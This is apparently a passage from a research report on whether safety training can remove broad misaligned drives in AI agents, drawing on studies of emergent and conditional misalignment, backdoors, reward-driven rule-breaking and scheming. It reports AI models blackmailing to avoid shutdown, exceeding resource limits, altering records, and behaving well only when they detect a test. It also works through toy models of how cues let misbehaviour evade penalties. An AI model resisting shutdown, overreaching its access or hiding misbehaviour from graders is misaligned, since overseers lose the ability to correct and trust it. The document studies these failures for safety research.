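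*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested more directly whether the cause exists before the bad training. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity define a small set of directions, or subspace. The subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, although the model had not yet been trained on anything bad.

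Nadaf then blocked this subspace at different times:

| What Nadaf did | Effect on broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Blocked the subspace throughout the bad training | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% of answers |
| Blocked a random subspace of the same size instead | Almost no change, at 27.5% |
| Blocked the subspace only after the bad training | Fell by about a third |
| Added the subspace to the original model | Rose to as much as 45.4% of answers |

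The first row is weak evidence because the blocked model didn't learn the bad advice in the training data either, so it may have had nothing to generalize. The third row matters more for penalties. Once the misbehaviour had formed, blocking its apparent source removed only about a third of it. Nadaf could not tell whether the rest had shifted to other routes or whether blocking works less well at that stage.

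Three attempts to edit the cause out of the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf removed the subspace from some of the weights, then added the persona directions to the model's activations. The edited model misbehaved at the same dose as an unedited one. This shows that it could still play a bad character, but is weaker evidence about whether it was inclined to, because the same test also makes a model without that inclination misbehave. The edits also targeted weights that had little to do with the misbehaviour. Gradient training has an advantage here because it changes whichever weights affect the penalized output, without anyone having to find them first.

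### A toy model of gating

A model with two weights shows how a penalty divides its effect between a shared cause and an exception. Let the log-odds of overreaching in some context be

w + g·c

The weight w is the general disposition, which applies in every context. The number c is the strength of a cue, such as a formal test layout or a line about a reviewer, and g is the model's weight on that cue. The cue appears only in contexts that safety training includes, so everywhere else c is zero and the log-odds equal w.

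At the start w = 2 and g = 0, so the model ignores the cue and overreaches 88% of the time everywhere. Safety training then lowers the log-odds in its own contexts to −4, a rate of 1.8%. A small push of size δ on the log-odds changes w by δ and g by δ·c, because the slope with respect to each weight is the number that multiplies it. Add up all the pushes and call the total s. Training ends with w = 2 + s and g = s·c, so

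2 + s + s·c² = −4, which gives s = −6 / (1 + c²)

With c = 1, s is −3. Both weights fall by 3, so w ends at −1 and the rate outside training drops from 88% to 27%. With c = 3, s is only −0.6, so w ends at 1.4 and g at −1.8. The sum in training is again 1.4 − 3 × 1.8 = −4, but the rate outside training is still 80%.

| Strength of the cue, c | Final w | Final g | Rate in training contexts | Rate elsewhere |
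|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | −2.8 | −2.4 | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 1.8% | 80% |

The share of the improvement that reaches other contexts is 1 / (1 + c²), which is a half for c = 1 and a tenth for c = 3. When the cue is strong, a small change in g can produce most of the improvement in the training contexts, and once the model behaves well there, further training changes w little. This happens without the model aiming to keep its disposition. More training helps little. With c = 3, continuing until the log-odds in training reach −7 lowers the rate elsewhere only to 75%.

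Variety changes this. Suppose that training covers k kinds of context equally often, and that each kind has a cue of its own with its own weight. Every penalty pushes on w, but each cue's weight gets a push only when its own kind of context comes up. If w changes by s in total, each cue's weight changes by s·c/k, and

s = −6 / (1 + c²/k)

With c = 3 and ten kinds of context, w ends at about −1.2 and the rate elsewhere is 24%, compared with 80% for one kind. With a hundred kinds, the rate elsewhere is 2.9%. But if all hundred also share one cue of strength 3, such as a sign that a grader is present, the rate elsewhere is 80% again.

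The derivation assumes plain gradient steps. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so in this model it moves w and g by equal amounts. With a single cue of c = 3, the rate outside training ends at 62% under Adam, compared with 80% under plain gradient steps.

The toy model leaves out a good deal. It fixes the strength of the cue in advance, whereas a real network can get better at detecting a cue during training, as the scratchpad models apparently did with the missing tag. It has one general weight, while the OpenAI work found several features that drive misbehaviour and others that restrain it. It treats all contexts outside training as the same and assumes that the grader catches every bad act. It also starts with g at zero, whereas a backdoored model already has a strong cue weight and so needs very little change to pass.

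### Conditions that favour removal

Together, the toy model and the experiments suggest that a penalty is more likely to weaken a disposition everywhere when the training contexts vary widely, when no easy cue separates them from other contexts, and when the behaviour has a shared cause. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* barely met any of these conditions. Its penalized prompts were all attempts to elicit one phrase, an exact string separated them from the real trigger, and the behaviour had been narrow from the start.

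There is little direct evidence on the effect of variety. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects. This moved the model's preferences further towards misaligned answers than the subjects' separate effects could explain, but the extra movement was only about a tenth of the total, and the rate of misaligned answers did not clearly rise. If good data behave the same way, spreading penalties over many kinds of task should help somewhat, apart from any benefit of having more examples.

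The condition about cues is the hardest to check, because a model may detect cues that the developer doesn't notice. Varying the tasks doesn't help if they all run in the same simulated office, with the same file names and the same style of instruction.

Persona features make it plausible that some broad dispositions have a shared cause. But an acquisitive drive could be several habits with separate origins. An agent might ask for administrator rights because it learned to do so after commands failed, and hoard computing time because longer runs used to score better. Penalizing the first habit might then not affect the second, even though an observer would describe both as a drive for resources.

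A developer can test for this by training against overreach in nine kinds of task and measuring it before and after in a tenth kind left out of training. If overreach falls nearly as far in the tenth as in the other nine, the habits probably share a cause that training has affected. The result means little unless the tenth kind also lacks whatever cues the nine have in common, so the developer has to test it in a different environment and without signs of a grader.

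## The objection that safety data covers only some contexts

A drive that acts in many kinds of task gives safety training many chances to correct it, but the correction may not extend beyond the tasks that training includes. Penalties could bring overreach close to zero in the contexts that safety training samples and leave it almost as common as before in the rest. The model would then overreach mainly in contexts unlike those in its safety data. The broad drive would have become a conditional one, much like a backdoor, although nobody planted it and the model never tried to hide anything.

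This objection is only to premise 4, that penalties in many contexts change the common cause. It can hold even if training penalizes the drive thousands of times and each penalty works in its own context, so the number of penalties doesn't answer it.

Zvi Mowshowitz set out a version of the objection in his January 2024 essay on *Sleeper Agents*. In his account, an undesired behaviour X arises and developers train against it. The model learns rules that amount to not doing X within a set S of situations that resemble the tests in key ways, but it still does X when a case outside S comes up. Mowshowitz allowed that S might cover 99% or even 99.999% of possible queries, in which case things could go well until somebody searched for the remaining cases or hit one by chance.

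Mowshowitz also described a second route to the same result. The model may learn to avoid another behaviour, Y, that nearly always accompanies X in the tests, and still do X when it can do so without Y. For an acquisitive drive, X might be keeping more access than a task needs, and Y might be asking for administrator rights. An agent that had learned only to stop asking could still keep a password it found during an earlier job.

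### What clean tests can miss

Suppose that safety data covers 95% of the situations in which people use an agent. Inside that coverage the agent overreaches in 0.01% of tasks, and outside it in 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how much a small gap can matter. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

If the developer tests only covered situations, it will measure a rate of 0.01%, when the true rate is about 50 times higher. In a million tasks, the agent would overreach about 95 times in covered situations and 5,000 times in the rest. More training of the same kind would hardly help, because cutting the covered rate tenfold, to 0.001%, would still leave the overall rate at 0.50%.

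The average also doesn't show how unevenly the failures are distributed. If all of a company's tasks fell in the 5% that the safety data doesn't cover, its agent would overreach in one task out of ten, however good the published test results were. Someone who wanted the agent to misbehave could deliberately choose such tasks.

The objection depends on the 10% rate outside the contexts that the safety data covers. If safety training had lowered that rate to 0.01% as well, the gap in coverage would do no harm. So the objection holds only if good behaviour spreads too little beyond the data, and experiments can measure how much it spreads.

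### Poisoned recipes

The closest test of the objection is in *Conditional misalignment*, which Jan Dubiński, Jan Betley and colleagues published in April 2026. They tried several remedies that stop models from showing emergent misalignment on the usual tests. Then they changed the test questions slightly to resemble the bad training data. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears only after such a change.

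For one experiment, researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves in a baked cod, while the other recipes were all safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures that were 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions about things other than recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

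GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked for historical guests for a seafood dinner, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, matched the original model's. A developer who relied on the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA would have missed the misalignment.

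The paper picked these three questions from the eight, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between questions. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes. Still, the misbehaviour was much broader than the condition that triggered it. A mention of the sea drew bad answers that had nothing to do with poisoning food.

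The experiment is a flawed model of safety training because the model saw the good and bad examples together and never saw a safe fish recipe, so it could learn the exception as directly as the rule. The experiment shows that a model can confine broad misbehaviour to a gap in its good data, but not that later penalties would confine an already broad drive to such a gap.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

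Dubiński's team also mixed bad and good data that had little in common. The bad data was the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment, and the good data was HHH chat, with user messages from an Anthropic dataset and answers by GPT-4.1. The team tested the models on the eight standard questions, with and without a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

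| Model | Share of insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't cause them. A training mixture with only 5% insecure code still produced some misaligned answers. Other reminders of programming, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate, so the condition, unlike a typical planted trigger, wasn't tied to one exact string.

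On average, the rate under the coding prompt rose with the share of bad code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the team trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the peaks remained. Nobody has a good explanation for the peaks, and they make it hard to estimate the size of a leftover problem from the size of the bad dataset.

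These rates, at 22% and above, are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that good data in one context fixes behaviour in another. The bad code was still training the model to behave badly in coding contexts while the chat data trained it to behave well elsewhere. The objection describes an easier case, in which the uncovered contexts are merely missing from safety training. The order of training matters, and the team's next experiment changed it.

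### Ten thousand good conversations after the bad code

In this run the researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of HHH chat. This sequence is much closer to what a developer would do after finding a misaligned model. After 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.1% of the time. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%.

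The nearest published starting rate is 25.0%, from the mixture with 90% insecure code. If the model trained only on code began at about that level, the chat data removed about 98% of its misbehaviour under the coding prompt, even though none of that data was designed to correct behaviour in that setting. This is strong evidence for carry-over. By contrast, most of the Llama backdoors survived HHH training, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because their training used far more data than the single pass over insecure code here.

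The remaining 0.41% still supports the objection, because the original model's rate was zero and the retrained model would have looked fixed on the standard questions. By the definitions used here, the chat training achieved suppression, though a very thorough one. The exact figure may not be reliable, since it represents only about ten bad answers out of 2,400 (eight questions with 100 answers each, over three training runs). In the retrained model that the paper examines question by question, the bad answers came from two of the eight questions.

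The leftover effect is credible because the same researchers found the pattern again in GPT-4.1, in GPT-4o with chat data built on a different set of prompts, and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, where it persisted after about 43,000 good examples.

Evidence from outside the team covers a different remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a system prompt to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem called for, hoping the model won't show it without the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Riché and nielsrolf, who argue that this teaches the model to condition its behaviour on the prompt. It also cites Bejjani, who trained a small Llama model on risky financial advice. In Bejjani's runs, the prompts that best prevented general misbehaviour were also the strongest triggers for it afterwards. These results independently support the idea that a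 remedy can leave bad behaviour in place under certain conditions, but they don't replicate the 0.41% figure.

### Conditions that a tester would not guess

A developer who knew which contexts the safety data missed could add them to the training set, but Dubiński's inoculation experiments suggest that finding them may be hard. The team trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models gave that name almost every time.

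The original prompt brought the persona back, as expected. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite, also brought it back at substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied widely between copies that differed only in their random seed. Given one harmless prompt about being funny while roleplaying, copies claimed to be Hitler anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

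A second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower condition that only close paraphrases could meet. So the conditions that training leaves behind can be narrow or broad, and a developer can't assume either.

Some changes to the training reduced the remaining misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong trivia answers on its own outputs instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on another model's answers alone, and 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning behind the answers. This matters for the exposure argument because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs and usually on its reasoning. But the experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and training on its own outputs did not clearly help a third model, Qwen3-32B.

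### From chat to agent tasks

The most obvious gap in safety data is that most safety training focuses on what a model writes to a user, while people now use the same models as agents that send emails, move files and run code. A model with an acquisitive drive would mostly act on it through tools. *Conditional misalignment* reports an earlier finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that RLHF on chat-like prompts removed misalignment on chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some agent tasks.

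Research on refusals shows a similar gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested each harmful request as a plain chat message and in two versions with tools available. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat messages, but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools. This gap appeared in all five model families. A weaker signal along the internal direction associated with refusal explained only part of the failure.

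In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), by contrast, training on text alone sometimes greatly reduced harmful tool use. The researchers taught models to refuse harmful requests in writing, using no tool calls and none of the 296 harmful behaviours in the test. The share of harmful requests for which the model used a tool fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three models kept the harmless behaviour that the team tested. The method did not work equally well on every model, and each result comes from a single training run. The researchers concluded that text training is not a reliable way to control tool use.

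*ClawSafety* (2026) cites a finding by Plaut that safety training in agents persists when developers later optimise for helpfulness, but that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs between agent tasks and chat. *ClawSafety* treats this as support for the view that safety in chat doesn't fully carry over to agents. The support is weak, because a different trade-off could favour either setting.

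The two refusal studies concern harmful requests. Refusing one is different from not using unneeded access, as the AgentAlign result showed when training on refusals failed to curb needless use of broad tools. The refusal studies bear on drives only by showing that what a model learns in text sometimes carries over to its actions and sometimes doesn't.

### Training on the test and training on principles

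Anthropic met the coverage problem in its released Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether some part of training had encouraged this and concludes that a gap in the safety data was largely responsible. Nearly all of that data was chat without tools. The paper suggests that where the data gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

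They then compared ways to close the gap, using Claude Sonnet 4 and averaging results across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
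| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The second row is evidence against the idea that covering the right contexts will fix a drive. Every example showed the assistant declining a temptation very like the ones in the tests, yet the rate fell by only a third. Better answers to similar prompts reduced it far more. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the tests.

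The last row suggests the opposite. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. This is very different from an agent deciding whether to blackmail someone, yet the advice data matched the best test-like data with about 1/28 of the tokens, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

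The team also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing chat environments, and scores on the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were never useful in those environments. One possible reason is that the absence of tools had been a cue for good behaviour, as in the toy model of gating. The experiment doesn't separate this from other effects of varied data.

These tests come closer to testing for an acquisitive drive than questions about making money quickly do, because the agent takes drastic action to keep its position. But if the model was continuing a story, its misbehaviour may not have come from a stable drive. A drive that was rewarded throughout training might be much more resistant to 3 million tokens of good advice.

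### Conflicting evidence on how far training spreads

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the text a model is trained on before alignment training affects how the alignment training generalizes. They trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the model should follow, and then fine-tuned them. This method substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tests. Two models with identical fine-tuning could also end up with different values, depending on the documents. On this evidence, coverage alone can't predict the result of safety training.

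OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result with a related method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model worse in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On realistic chat and agent tests, models scored much the same whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. In Kutasov's experiments, by contrast, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

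Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier. The two are compatible if training on some datasets has broad effects but training on most doesn't, but then a developer needs a way to tell which kind a new dataset is.

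Later work by Anthropic also shows that good results on one set of tests can leave failures undiscovered in less familiar scenarios. After the company reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases don't show how often agents fail, because a broad search for failures will usually find some.

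### What partial coverage would need

The natural reply is that developers can widen coverage, and that coverage needn't be complete if good behaviour carries over to the remaining contexts. The earlier example shows how much carry-over this requires. Suppose the agent overreached in 10% of tasks everywhere before safety training, which then cut the rate to 0.01% in covered contexts, a fall of about 7 in the log-odds. The table shows the effect of different shares of that fall carrying over to the other contexts.

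| Share of the fall that carries over | Rate outside coverage | Overall rate, 95% coverage | Overall rate, 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.51% | 0.11% |
| A tenth | 5.2% | 0.27% | 0.062% |
| Half | 0.33% | 0.026% | 0.013% |
| All | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If half of the fall carries over to uncovered contexts, 95% coverage does about as well as 99.8% coverage with no carryover. At 95% coverage, keeping the true rate within twice the rate in the covered tests requires the rate in uncovered contexts to fall to about 0.21%, a drop of 4.0 in log-odds. The chat training in Dubiński's sequential experiment produced a slightly larger drop under the coding prompt, about 4.4, if the model really started near 25%. A drop as large as the reply requires therefore has a precedent, but the refusal experiments and the test-like data in *Teaching Claude Why* show that developers can't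 count on it.

Tests of carry-over therefore need contexts that differ from the training data in more than minor details. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the difficulty with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is barely outside the training data, and the essay argues that most tests of AI models are like this. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from behind and seen from below through a glass table, is a much harder test. The essay compares this harder test to training a chatbot and hoping the result will generalise to running the world.

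Some fixes do work in settings moderately different from those they were developed in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the effects of training can extend beyond the test used to develop it. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and the situation of an agent controlling a company's accounts differs more from these benchmarks than the benchmarks differ from one another.

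Developers can also check for overreach by sampling tasks from real use. In the original example, a random sample of about 600 such tasks would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case, whereas tests in contexts the safety data covers would need about 30,000 tasks for the same chance. This works only if a grader can recognise overreach in unfamiliar tasks and the sample includes the rare settings where the drive affects behaviour. thezvi also suggested watching for small anomalies. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, developers should treat the model as unsafe until they can explain the difference, and not just train the phrase away where they saw it.

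Coverage can also fall after training. When a company first connects an agent to its payment system, the agent's weights don't change, but more of its work now lies outside its safety data. Earlier estimates of the outside rate may not apply to that work, particularly if the new access lets the agent gain more than any task in training did.

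## Drives that keep being rewarded or learn to hide

Extra access often helps an agent finish its work, so the training that makes agents capable may reward the same overreach that safety training penalizes. A planted backdoor gets no such reward, since the models in *Sleeper Agents* gained nothing by saying "I hate you" once safety training began. The broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code is also no longer rewarded once that training ends. An acquisitive drive could keep being rewarded for as long as developers train the agent on tasks, and premise 3 of the exposure argument would then fail even though the drive is openly expressed.

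### When the reward outweighs the penalty

Suppose that overreaching raises an agent's average reward in capability training by b, because the agent finishes more tasks. Safety training makes up a share f of all episodes and gives no credit for the extra access. Its grader catches an act of overreach with probability d, and each catch costs the agent c. As before, a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of overreaching, and p is the current rate. Capability training pushes that number up and safety training pushes it down, so the net push is

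p(1 − p) · [ (1 − f)·b − f·d·c ]

Only the bracketed term determines whether overreach becomes more or less common. It becomes rarer only if the penalty c is larger than (1 − f)·b / (f·d), where b is the gain. If a tenth of the episodes are safety training and the grader catches half of the overreach, the penalty has to be more than 18 times the gain. If the grader catches only a tenth of the overreach, it has to be more than 90 times the gain. The rate p affects only how fast the change happens, so an agent can receive thousands of penalties while its drive gets stronger.

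The net push can also change direction partway through training. With b = 0.2, c = 10, f = 10% and d = 50%, an agent that overreaches half the time everywhere gets a net push of −0.08, so the drive weakens. Suppose the agent then learns a cue that marks safety episodes, and overreaches in only 1% of those episodes but still in 50% of the others. It now avoids nearly all the penalties while keeping the rewards, and the net push on whatever the two settings share becomes +0.04. Gating left part of the drive untouched outside the safety data in the earlier toy model, but with a competing reward it also lets capability training build the drive back up.

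Overreach need not even cause the higher reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when training changes a model's probabilities, the average level of a trait in its responses changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that response's probability. This is the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to describe natural selection. It implies that a trait spreads if it merely tends to accompany good answers. If the agents that plan most carefully also happen to ask for the most access, rewarding careful planning will make requests for access more common.

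In one of their experiments, training strengthened or weakened a model's deference to suggestions, depending on how often the suggestions were right. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with prompts that mentioned an answer someone else had suggested. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, following a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time earns no more reward than guessing.

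Deferring to a hint is very different from gathering resources, and the model had only half a billion parameters. Soubki and colleagues also present the equation as a way to account for changes between two checkpoints, not to forecast them. Still, a developer could use it to check whether overreach is becoming more or less common before training ends. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

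### Rule-breaking that pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of a rewarded acquisitive drive. It uses tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, but where the highest reward requires breaking them. In one family of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs using local machines and requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit total requests across all accounts, but the tools don't enforce the limit. Exceeding it gets more real work done, and the reward measures that work accurately.

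Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on task reward alone, then compared it with a version that also lost one point whenever an episode's record contained a violation. In theory, compliance is the best policy if this penalty exceeds the gap between the best rule-breaking reward and the best compliant one. This is the condition above with d equal to 1 and both kinds of reward in every episode. The table shows results on the request tasks, with 48 attempts per figure.

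| | Original model | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke the limit and earned more than any compliant strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Made lawful use of extra requests when the limit was higher | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The last row shows that the model kept using the outside service when it had permission. This matters because a model could also avoid violations by becoming overly cautious.

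Rewarding rule-breaking in fewer training tasks slowed the learning but didn't prevent it. When only 25% of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the rate of profitable violations on the request tasks was 18.8% at a point where a model trained only on tasks that rewarded it had reached 81.3%. After 128 updates, the rate in the 25% run had reached 97.9%. This fits the formula, since tasks that allow the extra requests reduce the size of the push without reversing it.

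Penalties were less effective once a model had already learned to break the rules. When Shen continued training such a model with the penalty, profitable violations became less common than in a copy that continued on task reward alone, but Shen describes the result as partial mitigation. This comparison is more relevant to removal than the results in the table, which come from applying the penalty from the start.

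How far the lesson carried over varied a good deal:

| What the penalty training covered | Where Shen tested it | Without penalty training | With penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair and test reports | Sharing out limited resources (profitable violations) | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Resource limits | Releases whose evidence rules change midway (safe completion) | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Resource limits | Releases where an approval creates new duties (safe completion) | 27.1% | 62.5% |

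This is more favourable to premise 4 than the results on refusals, because penalising violations of one kind of rule also improved behaviour under another. But in the first row, more than half of the violations remained. The checker also caught every violation, whereas real graders miss some. All the tasks were built by the same method and stated their rules openly, but people rarely spell out how much access is too much.

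It is doubtful whether Shen's model acquired a drive at all. After training on task reward, violations that beat the compliant optimum rose from 6 to 34 of 48 attempts, while those that didn't fell from 7 to 2 (the latter counts are the first row of the first table minus the second). A model with a general appetite for requests would presumably take them whether or not they improved its result. The counts are small, though, and the trained model may just have been better at turning extra requests into work.

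### When good behaviour resists the reward

A competing reward doesn't always win. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained eleven chat models of up to 14 billion parameters using reinforcement learning with simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave higher marks for answers that pleased them in the short term. For example, an aspiring fashion model considering smoking to stay thin wanted to hear that it was a good idea. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each trained model treated gameable users than the others.

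In an environment where the model acted as a life coach, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models did more harm in an environment where a general assistant gave advice about a harmful habit the user had not yet tried (+0.81) and in one about politics (+0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to features of the environments, such as the role the prompt assigned and whether the model had to infer that a user was gameable. Most of the safety benchmarks they checked did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

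The main comparison varies the size of the model, not the amount of safety training, so it supports the paper's title only indirectly. The behaviours tested are also flattery and encouragement, neither of which involves acquiring anything. Two details about the net push are more useful here. In the life-coach environment, models could earn high marks safely, for instance through tone, so harmful answers had little advantage and b was small. The models also learned only from answers they had generated themselves, so a model that almost never gave harmful answers had almost none to reinforce. The factor p(1 − p), which weakens penalties as overreach becomes rare, also protects a well-behaved model from learning to overreach.

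That protection is weaker than it looks. Shen found that violations emerged on tasks where the original model had shown none, including nine tasks on which it had made 36 attempts. A model with a true violation rate of 8% would still show no violations in 36 attempts about one time in twenty, and reward can amplify a behaviour that starts at that rate quite quickly.

### How strong the drive is in current models

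If capability training regularly rewarded overreach more than safety training penalized it, today's most capable agents should overreach. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) tested frontier models for power-seeking by giving them control of a simulated Linux system. Its definition of power-seeking is similar to this report's definition of acquisitive drives, but also includes evading oversight and resisting shutdown. After correction for the automated judge's errors, the estimated rates of power-seeking were between 0 and about 5% per model. When models were explicitly prompted to seek power, the test detected it every time. Gaming the task's specification and resisting changes to a goal were more pronounced problems.

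Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning does not fully determine models' dispositions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team did not extend this conclusion to other model families. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, but did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

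These results make a strong, openly expressed drive unlikely in the models and settings tested, so a removal experiment would have little to remove. A direct test would train a model to gather access and resources across many kinds of task, including tasks where they don't help, and then try to remove the habit with penalties. None of these studies did that. Shen came closest, using a penalty to remove part of a habit that was rewarded.

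### A drive triggered by opportunity

A model without an acquisitive drive would score near zero on a test like *SysAdmin*, but so would a model that has the drive and recognizes the test. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an AI that wants to steal a fortune in Bitcoin but acts only when it can get away with it, so the opportunity is its trigger.

This kind of concealment could generalize to more situations than gating, which a test can expose by leaving out the learned cues. A model that reasons about whether it will be penalized could hold back even in an unfamiliar kind of test, if it works out that it is being tested. A grader could then find almost nothing to penalize, even if the drive is relevant to thousands of tasks.

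The main account of why a model might do this is the goal-guarding story, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. In this story, a model whose goals extend beyond its current training episode would generally prefer that future AIs share those goals. If it behaves badly, training will change it, so it deliberately does whatever earns reward. It expects to keep its goals and to have enough power later to make the wait worthwhile.

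The story depends on what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis, that playing along protects the model's goals. In the extreme version, the goals stop changing once the model starts aiming at reward, because its abilities are already aimed at reward as well as they can be, so training can improve only the abilities. In the looser version, the goals keep changing, but so little that the model still prefers playing along to the alternative.

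Carlsmith doubts the extreme version. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist is already trying to stack as well as possible, so under the extreme version only their skill should change. But it seems more likely that the altruist would come out loving well-stacked bricks, and perhaps caring less about altruism. The example works because a person's goals are mixed up with the habits, tastes and patterns of attention that also make up their skills. If a model's goals are like that, rewarding its good behaviour could wear the drive away even while the model hides it.

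Another reason for doubt is that a scheming model uses extra computation to think about training and check whether the moment has come to defect. Training may favour a model that simply does the task. How much this matters depends on how strongly training selects for efficiency. In *Sleeper Agents*, deceptive reasoning survived safety training even though it added computation without helping with the task.

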